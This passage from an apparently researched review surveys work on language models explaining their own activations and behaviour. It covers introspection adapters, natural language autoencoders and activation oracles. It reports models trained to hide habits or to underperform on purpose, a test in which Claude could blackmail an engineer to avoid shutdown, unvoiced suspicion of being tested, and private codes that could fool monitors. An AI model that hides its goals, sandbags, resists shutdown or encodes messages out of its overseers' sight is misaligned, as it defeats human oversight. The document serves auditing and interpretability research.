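| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping fitted in advance | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping started at random | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
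| Llama-3.1-8B, no training (best of five tries) | same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen or a Llama model almost nine times its size did. Its advantage was much larger on full activations, where even a Llama-3.1-8B that hadn't been trained to explain itself beat both other models when scored on the best of its five attempts.

But the 70B model's scores show that much of the difficulty in explaining another model comes from having to translate its activations. The 70B model gained ten points on features when the researchers first fitted its mapping so that the target's activations resembled its own. Qwen started from a random mapping, so its score of 70.3 may understate what it could do.

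The result for Llama-3-8B fits the hypothesis less well. This slightly earlier model, with the same architecture and very similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The differences among the three small Llamas on held-out features are within the noise. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version did better than the model itself, scoring 57.1 to its 43.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra skills from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch in activations.

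So the advantage on features probably comes from having similar representations rather than from being the same model. This fits the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model simply works in its own format. A developer who doesn't want a model to report on itself could train a close relative to report on it instead, though the relative might share its blind spots. A more similar model also needs fewer labels. With about 1,000 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

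The patching results need a different explanation. Qwen predicted its own patched answers 64.0% of the time, and Llama, trained on the same data, predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9%, more than Llama scored with the activation. Most of Qwen's success therefore didn't depend on reading an activation. Qwen could have learned which positions usually matter and combined that with its own prediction of what it would say next. Barez and colleagues cite a related finding that explainers can solve standard tests of this kind without access to the target's internals.

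The hint task showed the largest gap, 83.4% against 58.1%. Qwen's advantage here is rather mundane, because it can find out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question again, while Llama has to learn Qwen's answers to thousands of exam questions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage without any special training. A model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the substitute explanations all came from models in other families, so this comparison also can't show whether the advantage comes from being the same model or just a similar one.

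### A translator with 4,097 numbers

Retraining the explainer alters the model whose self-knowledge is in question. SelfIE (self-interpretation of embeddings) avoids this problem because it requires no training. It gives the model an activation in place of a word, but someone has to choose how strongly to scale that activation. The right scale varies between activations, and a wrong one can lead the model to make up a description.

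*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* leaves every weight of the model alone and trains only the conversion step. In its simplest form, the adapter turns an activation *h* into

f(*h*) = α*h* + *b*,

where α is a single number and *b* is a list as long as the activation. For an 8-billion-weight Llama, that makes 4,097 numbers to train.

For example, one feature in Llama had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" in the training database, which is far too general. At one scale, untrained SelfIE described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth", while the adapter described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". To score each description, the researchers had a model write texts to match it and checked whether those texts activated the feature. Texts based on the adapter's description activated it 100% of the time,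 compared with 2% for the label and 0% for untrained SelfIE's description.

The researchers picked that example because it was striking. Across features in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best adapter scored about 70% and the labels 50%. Some of that gap arose because the adapter had six different descriptions per feature to choose from. When the researchers added five paraphrases to each label, the labels scored 60%.

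The list *b*, which is the same for every activation, accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training loss. Given an empty activation, the adapter still produces generic descriptions in the style of its training labels. So the adapter mostly learned what a description should look like, and the activation supplies the particular content. A well-formed description is therefore not evidence that the activation contained what it describes.

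The adapter can sometimes recover a step that the model never writes down. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Across 500 questions like this, the adapter named the unstated step at some layer and position in 91% of cases, compared with 56% for untrained SelfIE. But for questions where both methods found the step, it appeared in only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions. The researchers knew which step to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to pick it out from all the other descriptions.

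### Getting a model to report its habits

An auditor usually has a broader question than what one activation contains: has training taught this model to do anything it shouldn't? Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a single add-on that makes a model answer this. The method has four steps:

1. Start from a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known habit. One downplays fire risks, another mentions tidal pools in any context, and another adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling.
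3. Train one small set of weight changes, the introspection adapter, so that each copy describes its own habit when the adapter is attached. The loss has the same form as Li and colleagues', averaged over all the copies.
4. Show the adapter pairs of accurate and inaccurate descriptions and train it to prefer the accurate ones, which reduces made-up reports.

The same adapter has to work on every copy, so it has to use whatever distinguishes one copy from another rather than memorise one confession.

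The researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to admit them. An AI agent questions each model, with or without extra tools, and makes ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. The lead is modest, and the test is generous because only one of the ten guesses has to be right. Still, the adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, and *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B is unreliable without help when it answers yes-or-no questions about its own objectives.

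Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, a stripped-down adapter on one layer kept 69% of the full version's performance, and adding a single fixed vector to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Similarly, in the concept-injection experiments, Gemma detected far more of the injected concepts after researchers removed the direction that makes it refuse requests. The adapter may also work partly by changing the role the model plays. In a small experiment on the same Llama, pushing the activations towards the character of a spy, without the adapter, matched the adapter's detection rate.

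The failures suggest that the adapter is better at noticing that a model has changed than at saying how:

- One test model had 52 habits that all served a hidden goal, scoring well with automated graders. It admitted 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without, but never the goal.
- The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33% of their replies mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't do this. The details were wrong, though. A typical reply was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which copies the adapter's training examples.
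- With the adapter attached, the base model, which has no planted habit, often reported habits from the training examples anyway.

Someone who can write the first words of the model's reply can also lead it to misreport its behavior. A misleading opening makes correct reports much rarer, and even a neutral one can lead the base model to claim a habit it doesn't have. The adapter neither causes this weakness, which the base model already has, nor fixes it. When a model admits to a habit, an auditor therefore still has to test whether it behaves that way.

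### Rewarding the right reasons

Other groups train models to give the everyday kind of explanation, the reasons for an answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made training labels by hiding each word of a text in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. When a model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, the word that, when hidden, lowered the probability of "negative" the most became the label for "which word mattered most?"

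This training raised how often a 13-billion-parameter model correctly named a word whose removal would flip its answer, from 14.0% to 25.5% of cases. Its success rate at editing one word to reverse its own answer rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others, so the model had learned more than a format.

These scores look poor partly because the test is strict. Even the labels passed it only 30% to 44% of the time. Many sentences have no single word that decides the answer, so a one-word explanation of them will fail no matter how well the model can explain its own computations.

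Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found that a model can learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to disclose it. They inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because he wanted to help. If the question instead says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now says that he wanted the credit, a faithful explanation should mention "secretly".

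The researchers first fine-tuned models to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' predictions and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still left the influential words out of their explanations. So the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the explanation directly. A model earned 1 point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it then rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a task outside the training set.

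This reward comes from the model's current behaviour at every step, unlike a fixed set of labels. But training on random words barely carried over to opinions stated by the user, and only in one of the two models. A developer would probably have to train for each kind of influence separately, which requires knowing what the influences are.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to general statements a model makes about its behaviour. If a model says that it refuses requests involving discrimination, it should refuse them. Li and colleagues point out that training can produce this agreement either by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match it.

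### When the labels are wrong

A model trained on labels can inherit their mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero and found that the label was vague or wrong in 43.5% of them. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer, and the rest involved very rarely active features or mistakes by the judge. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts but scored zero because the feature's label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

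As this case shows, a model can also do better than its labels. A line fitted through scattered points can be more accurate than any one of them, and random labelling errors may cancel out in the same way. Errors that all lean in one direction would not. If the language model that wrote the labels tends to overlook some kind of feature, its student will probably learn to overlook it too. (Natural language autoencoders avoid this by training without labels.)

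Labels can also go out of date, because fine-tuning a model to explain itself changes how it behaves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, expected this to be a problem and found that it need not be. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, using the loss

L = (error in explanations) + λ × (change in behaviour),

where λ sets how strongly training holds the behaviour in place. Some drift remained. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model sided with its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, although every label described the old one.

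The explanations also covered new behaviour. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain the answers, and it still explained 90.5% of them correctly. Swapping activations inside the trained model also tended to shift its answer and explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89. This is some of the better evidence that a trained explanation can draw on the same computation as the answer.

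The method tolerates only a limited amount of error. With λ at zero, the model described its old behaviour better than its new one. When the researchers corrupted labels at random, the effect survived as long as at least 70% agreed with the model's current behaviour, and collapsed at 60% or below. The agreement rate alone can't explain this, because the effect also survived training on a Llama model's labels, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. The wrong labels still reduced accuracy, from 88% to 69%.

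### Habits nobody planted

Researchers plant habits in models so that they know the right answer in advance, but a planted habit may be unusually easy to find. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces in the model that are unrelated to the prompt. For example, if a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation.

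An ordinary bias would already be in the base model, and so in every copy used to train an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this by planting two habits before training the adapter instead of after. The rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, though it was zero without an adapter. Because these habits were also planted, the experiment did not test ordinary biases directly.

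In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for odd responses in real conversations, guessed at the causes and tested each guess by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly predicted that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Because the cause was in the prompt, a search for out-of-place concepts would not have found it. Three activation-reading tools that had helped auditors find planted habits did not help predict the effects of such edits.

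With training, two Qwen models learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to planted hints, which they had never trained on. But they did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. There was also no sign of privileged access when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on data about both models. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found a 25-point gap on hints between the same two models.

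A yes-or-no prediction about an edit is of limited use, since anyone who has thought of the edit can try it. A written explanation could point to a cause the reader hadn't considered, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write explanations. These helped weaker models predict what the target would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This may be partly because the training examples were the investigating agent's own explanations, many of which the researchers think were partly wrong.

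## How can an explanation be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

No experiment gives the right description of a feature or an activation, so researchers judge a description by how well another model can use it. Given only a good description, a model should be able to predict when the feature responds, or even reconstruct the activation.

### Predicting when a neuron responds

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried the prediction test on the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. A neuron is a single unit of the network that responds to each token with one number. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's responses and wrote a short explanation, such as "city names". GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to an unmarked passage, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Li and colleagues later used this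 method, known as simulation scoring, to score descriptions of whole activations.

Over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts the OpenAI researchers' own warning that even a high score cannot distinguish an explanation of what a neuron does from one that only describes something correlated with it. Suppose a neuron responds to city names and all the test passages come from travel guides. The explanation "places with hotels" would predict its responses nearly as well as "city names", but would fail on a history of medieval sieges.

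Later in 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons responded to all the texts that fitted GPT-4's explanations and to no others. They also checked whether changing a neuron changed how the model handled the concept in its explanation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

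Simulation is still a standard way to score feature labels. Newer studies also have a reader make predictions, but about the target model's behaviour instead of a neuron's. Karvonen and colleagues found that their activation-reading tools did not help predictor models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google predict the effects of prompt edits. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases, so they rarely told a reader why the model acted as it did.

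### A round trip through English

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a piece of English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the method that Anthropic announced in May 2026:

1. The target reads a text. The researchers copy its activation *h* at one position, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
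2. A copy of the target, called the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets describing it.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and outputs a guess at the activation, *ĥ*. This copy keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from.
4. Training reduces the loss L = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the activation and the guess, averaged over many activations.

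The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the real activation as the right answer. The verbalizer has no correct description to copy, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor guessed the activation most closely.

Starting from plain copies of the target did not work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The team therefore gave both copies a warm start by training them on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During the main training,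 a penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable.

The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Suppose, for example, that a chronicle of Korean kings produces the activation (1, 0) and a recipe produces (0, 1). The two activations average (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from that average. If the reconstructor recovers the recipe's activation exactly but returns (0.8, 0.6) for the chronicle's, its squared errors are 0 for the recipe and 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 for the chronicle. Its average squared error is 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

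The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### False explanations with good scores

The score does not depend on whether the description is true. If the description of the chronicle named the wrong king and the reconstructor still guessed (0.8, 0.6), the score would still be 0.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls this the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. Similarly, you can find a library book by its shelf mark without learning much about its contents.

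Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how false an autoencoder's explanations can be while its FVE stays high. They trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with falsehoods. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with an honest warm start. The share of claims that were plausible given the text was low for both, at 0.7% for this autoencoder and 7.6% for the honest version.

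A false description can score well because the reconstructor needs only a few true details. Each description ends with a paragraph about the last token of the text, and Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained on those last paragraphs alone scored 0.67. The false claims also tended to stay close to the right theme, which may have helped.

Zhang and Turner also had Claude end every honest summary with a call to destroy Carthage. The sentence used up limited space without helping the reconstructor, so training removed it within 100 steps. Training therefore seems good at removing padding, but it can leave in a false claim that helps the reconstructor recover the right activation.

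Ordinary autoencoders make many such claims. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not include. Zhang and Turner report that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore reads descriptions for their themes and trusts a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

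The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training in the Claude autoencoders, but results on open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims either had no support in the source text or contradicted it. These figures may overstate the problem a little, because a claim about what the model expects next could be true of the activation without support in the text.

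Reconstruction provides only a weak check on whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the difference was noisy. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead changed specific claims to false alternatives and found that reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed many things that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction depended mostly on the description's general topic, since rewording the description did little harm but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction.

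The score can also fail to reward a true description. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess is, on average, no closer than before, and the verbalizer's score does not improve. They instead train the reconstructor on the whole range of activations that fit a description. This kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

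Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the text and likely continuations, and used the results as a reward. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described an announcement from a Korean language programme as an "academic event" that was "likely" at a university. Applying the reward only for a short final phase improved accuracy without much of this vagueness.

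### Private codes

A more worrying possibility is that the verbalizer and reconstructor come to use English words in a way that only they understand. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that the reconstruction score could never reveal this. The argument is short:

1. Take any verbalizer and reconstructor, with any score.
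2. Change the verbalizer so that it consistently swaps certain statements, for example writing "rewarded" wherever it used to write "penalised", and the reverse.
3. Change the reconstructor so that it swaps them back before it reads the text.
4. Every guess is the same as before, so the score is the same too.
5. A person who reads the text now believes the opposite of what the original descriptions would have told them.

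Therefore, no score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof does not show that training produces such codes, and the warm start discourages them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. It would probably have fallen much further if the descriptions had used a code that depended on exact wording.

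But private codes do appear in simpler settings. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on texts made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor learned to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor that read the same descriptions got little from the false wording but could still use the true claims. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two of Anthropic's released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Testing descriptions on an outside reader seems like a sensible precaution.

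### What a reader can learn from the text

The descriptions convey a surprising amount despite all these false claims. When Lek and colleagues tested the four released autoencoders, a judge that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

That task may be easy for anyone who knows the topic. Denamganaï made it harder by writing a true account of each conversation and eight false ones that differed in a detail or two, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". He scored each judge on a scale where 0% is its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were far more useful when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.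 A reader can use them to identify which conversation an activation came from, but they are a poor guide to exactly what was said in it.

An autoencoder is useful for what it reveals beyond the text of a conversation. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period when a book was written. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. The activations apparently held information that the model failed to use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so part of the benefit came from Qwen's limited ability to infer these facts from text.

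Injected concepts provide a cleaner test, because the text contains no clues to them. In the forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an autoencoder read activations from neutral text with and without an added concept. It named the concept 46% of the time when the concept was added at moderate strength, and never when no concept was added.

Researchers can also test whether editing a description changes what the target does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description that mentioned Claude's planned rhyme, "rabbit", to mention a mouse instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is better evidence than the FVE because it uses Claude's own behaviour. It supports the description's main point,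 but not its other details, such as the nonexistent white jacket.

Even a correct description may not have come from the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation holds. In one test, they initialized the verbalizer from a model with a planted secret, so its weights already held some knowledge of that secret. Their instructions for the warm-start summaries were also, in their words, "deliberately" leading, because they asked Claude to imagine another model's thoughts. They say this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

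### Suspicion that the model does not voice

Anthropic has used the method to look for cases where Claude suspects it is in a safety test without saying so. In one test, Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. When Claude declined, its written reasoning contained no suspicion, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

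Nobody can look up what Claude really suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to make suspicion more or less likely, and checked whether their measure moved with them. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50. They made three comparisons:

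- **Tests and real use.** Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. According to Anthropic, the figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems, SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a direction in activation space that they had obtained from prompts telling Claude it was being tested. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
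- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were within the noise.

These results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing, but it is less clear whether the model suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an activation representing benchmark formatting, or the artificial feel of a prompt, would give the same results. Some examples that the grader counted as awareness fit this reading rather well. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", which a model could represent without concluding that it is being watched. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting,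 because the steering direction came from a statement about testing. But it shows only that the autoencoder can detect the idea of testing when someone has inserted it.

The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least in those conversations. The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the voiced suspicion gave no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations and do not treat 20% awareness as a 20% degree of belief.

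### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about a target model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they give the target model a hidden instruction, copy its activations from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to identify the instruction.

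Asking a question directly is more convenient than waiting for the right topic to turn up in a description, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass an electronic lock, the answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names. A description written without a question has no such cue, and it can also raise something nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. That led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

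It is also hard to tell whether an oracle is using the activation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read activations from just before the target answered A or B, and predicted the answer barely better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). On arithmetic problems, it made up numbers. When the researchers asked about topics censored in China, the oracle answered more readily without any activation, since it was built from a model that already knew the facts. But it guessed nearby words in a chain of thought better than a model that had only the text, so it was probably getting some information from the activations. On Denamganaï's lists of near-identical accounts, a judge using an oracle's answers scored 19%, about as poorly as with the autoencoders' descriptions.

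### Information that may not fit into words

Some of what a model computes may have no good description in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it in the activations. If a model can't state safety-relevant information like this, a verbalizer built from the same model might miss it too.

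Denamganaï's work may show explanations omitting information that the activations contain. He gave models a multiple-choice question with a hint. In both models he tested, a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the activations, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and an activation oracle's answers revealed little about its effect.

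This doesn't show that words could not have expressed it, since "The hint changed the answer" is an ordinary English sentence. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information might not reach a description: the activation may not contain it, reconstruction may not reward it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. Denamganaï's probe makes the first reason unlikely in his case. Bazzani and Mossing's training runs give some support to the second, because descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem while the reconstruction score was still improving. An auditor might get more useful descriptions by stopping training early or changing what it rewards.

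An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters. The standard method also reads only one layer. In a test on a model with a planted secret motive, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network picked up the motive, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through found only some of the habits the motive produced. Bazzani and Mossing's version reads 28 layers at once but has to reconstruct only one of them.

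### What a description costs

Training a natural language autoencoder takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can often be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model, so a developer may not have to train a new one for every version.

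Running the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, but real audits often involve longer ones.

Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. With stretches of 64 tokens, the same transcript needs about 156 descriptions instead of 10,000. This is worthwhile only if the information is spread across many tokens. Averaging helped reveal that a model had made up a record or a citation, since the signs appeared throughout the invented passage. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mostly at a single token.

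For some questions, it is cheaper to edit the prompt and rerun the model. The agent that Karvonen and colleagues used to do this costs about $1 to $2 per investigation, with 5 to 15 edits in each, and needs no access to activations. But this works only when someone can guess what to edit and can trust the model to behave the same way in the rerun. A model that recognises tests may behave differently.

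## Is it provable that no system can fully explain itself?

Better training might fix all the failures described so far. But some writers think logic itself prevents a system from fully explaining itself. Their arguments concern the room a system has to store a model of itself, Gödel's and Rice's theorems, and self-prediction. Each argument has its own premises, and some hold up much better than others.

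### Can a system contain a complete model of itself?

The argument from size goes as follows:

1. To explain itself fully, a system needs a complete model of itself.
2. It has to store that model inside itself, next to everything else it contains.
3. A complete model must include the part that stores the model, and so a model of the model, and so on for ever.
4. No finite system has room for all this.

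The idea has some merit. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* grants that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of reasoning about a world from inside it, observes that an agent smaller than its world can't store an accurate, detailed model of that world. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out a similar problem for neural networks, which can't output all their weights at once because each additional output needs at least one more weight.

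But step 3 is wrong about programs. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the line writes out all of it again, including the quotation. This doesn't require endlessly nested quotations, because the same quoted words supply first the instruction and then the quotation. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same method in his design for a self-reproducing machine. One component builds a machine from a description while another copies the description, as the biologist Sydney Brenner explains in an interview for Web of Stories.

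Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends the idea to any task. Let *p*(*y*, *x*) be anything a computer can work out from a program's code *y* and an input *x*. Then there is a program *n* whose output on every *x* is *p*(*n*, *x*), as if someone had handed it its own code. The proof is short:

1. For any program *e* that takes two inputs, let *s*(*e*) be the program "run *e* with the code of *e* as its first input". Producing *s*(*e*) only takes pasting *e* into a template.
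2. Let *e* be the program that takes *z* and *x* and computes *p*(*s*(*z*), *x*).
3. Let *n* be *s*(*e*). On input *x*, it runs *e* on the code of *e* and on *x*, which gives *p*(*s*(*e*), *x*), and that is *p*(*n*, *x*).

If *p* returns *y*, the result is a quine. If *p* counts the characters in *y*, the result is a program that reports its own length. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself. Neural networks can also describe themselves, even with fewer outputs than weights. In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), the network takes a weight's position as input and predicts that weight's value, so a few outputs can cover all the weights.

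Part of the size argument is correct. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, but a smaller part with *k* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so it cannot hold a different record for each state of the whole machine. This limit matters less for a language model than it may seem, because the model's weights are fixed and a developer can keep a copy of them in a file.

The recursion theorem also guarantees only that a suitable program exists. It doesn't give Haiku a readable copy of its own weights. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* credits von Neumann with the point that a system can contain a description of itself supplied from outside, but in general can't obtain one by inspecting itself. One reason is that no general procedure can recover a program's rules from its behaviour.

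Even a system that has its own description may not understand it. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, can't answer questions about what that code does. A model with its own weights file would be in much the same position, as is anyone else who has the file.

### What Gödel's theorem covers

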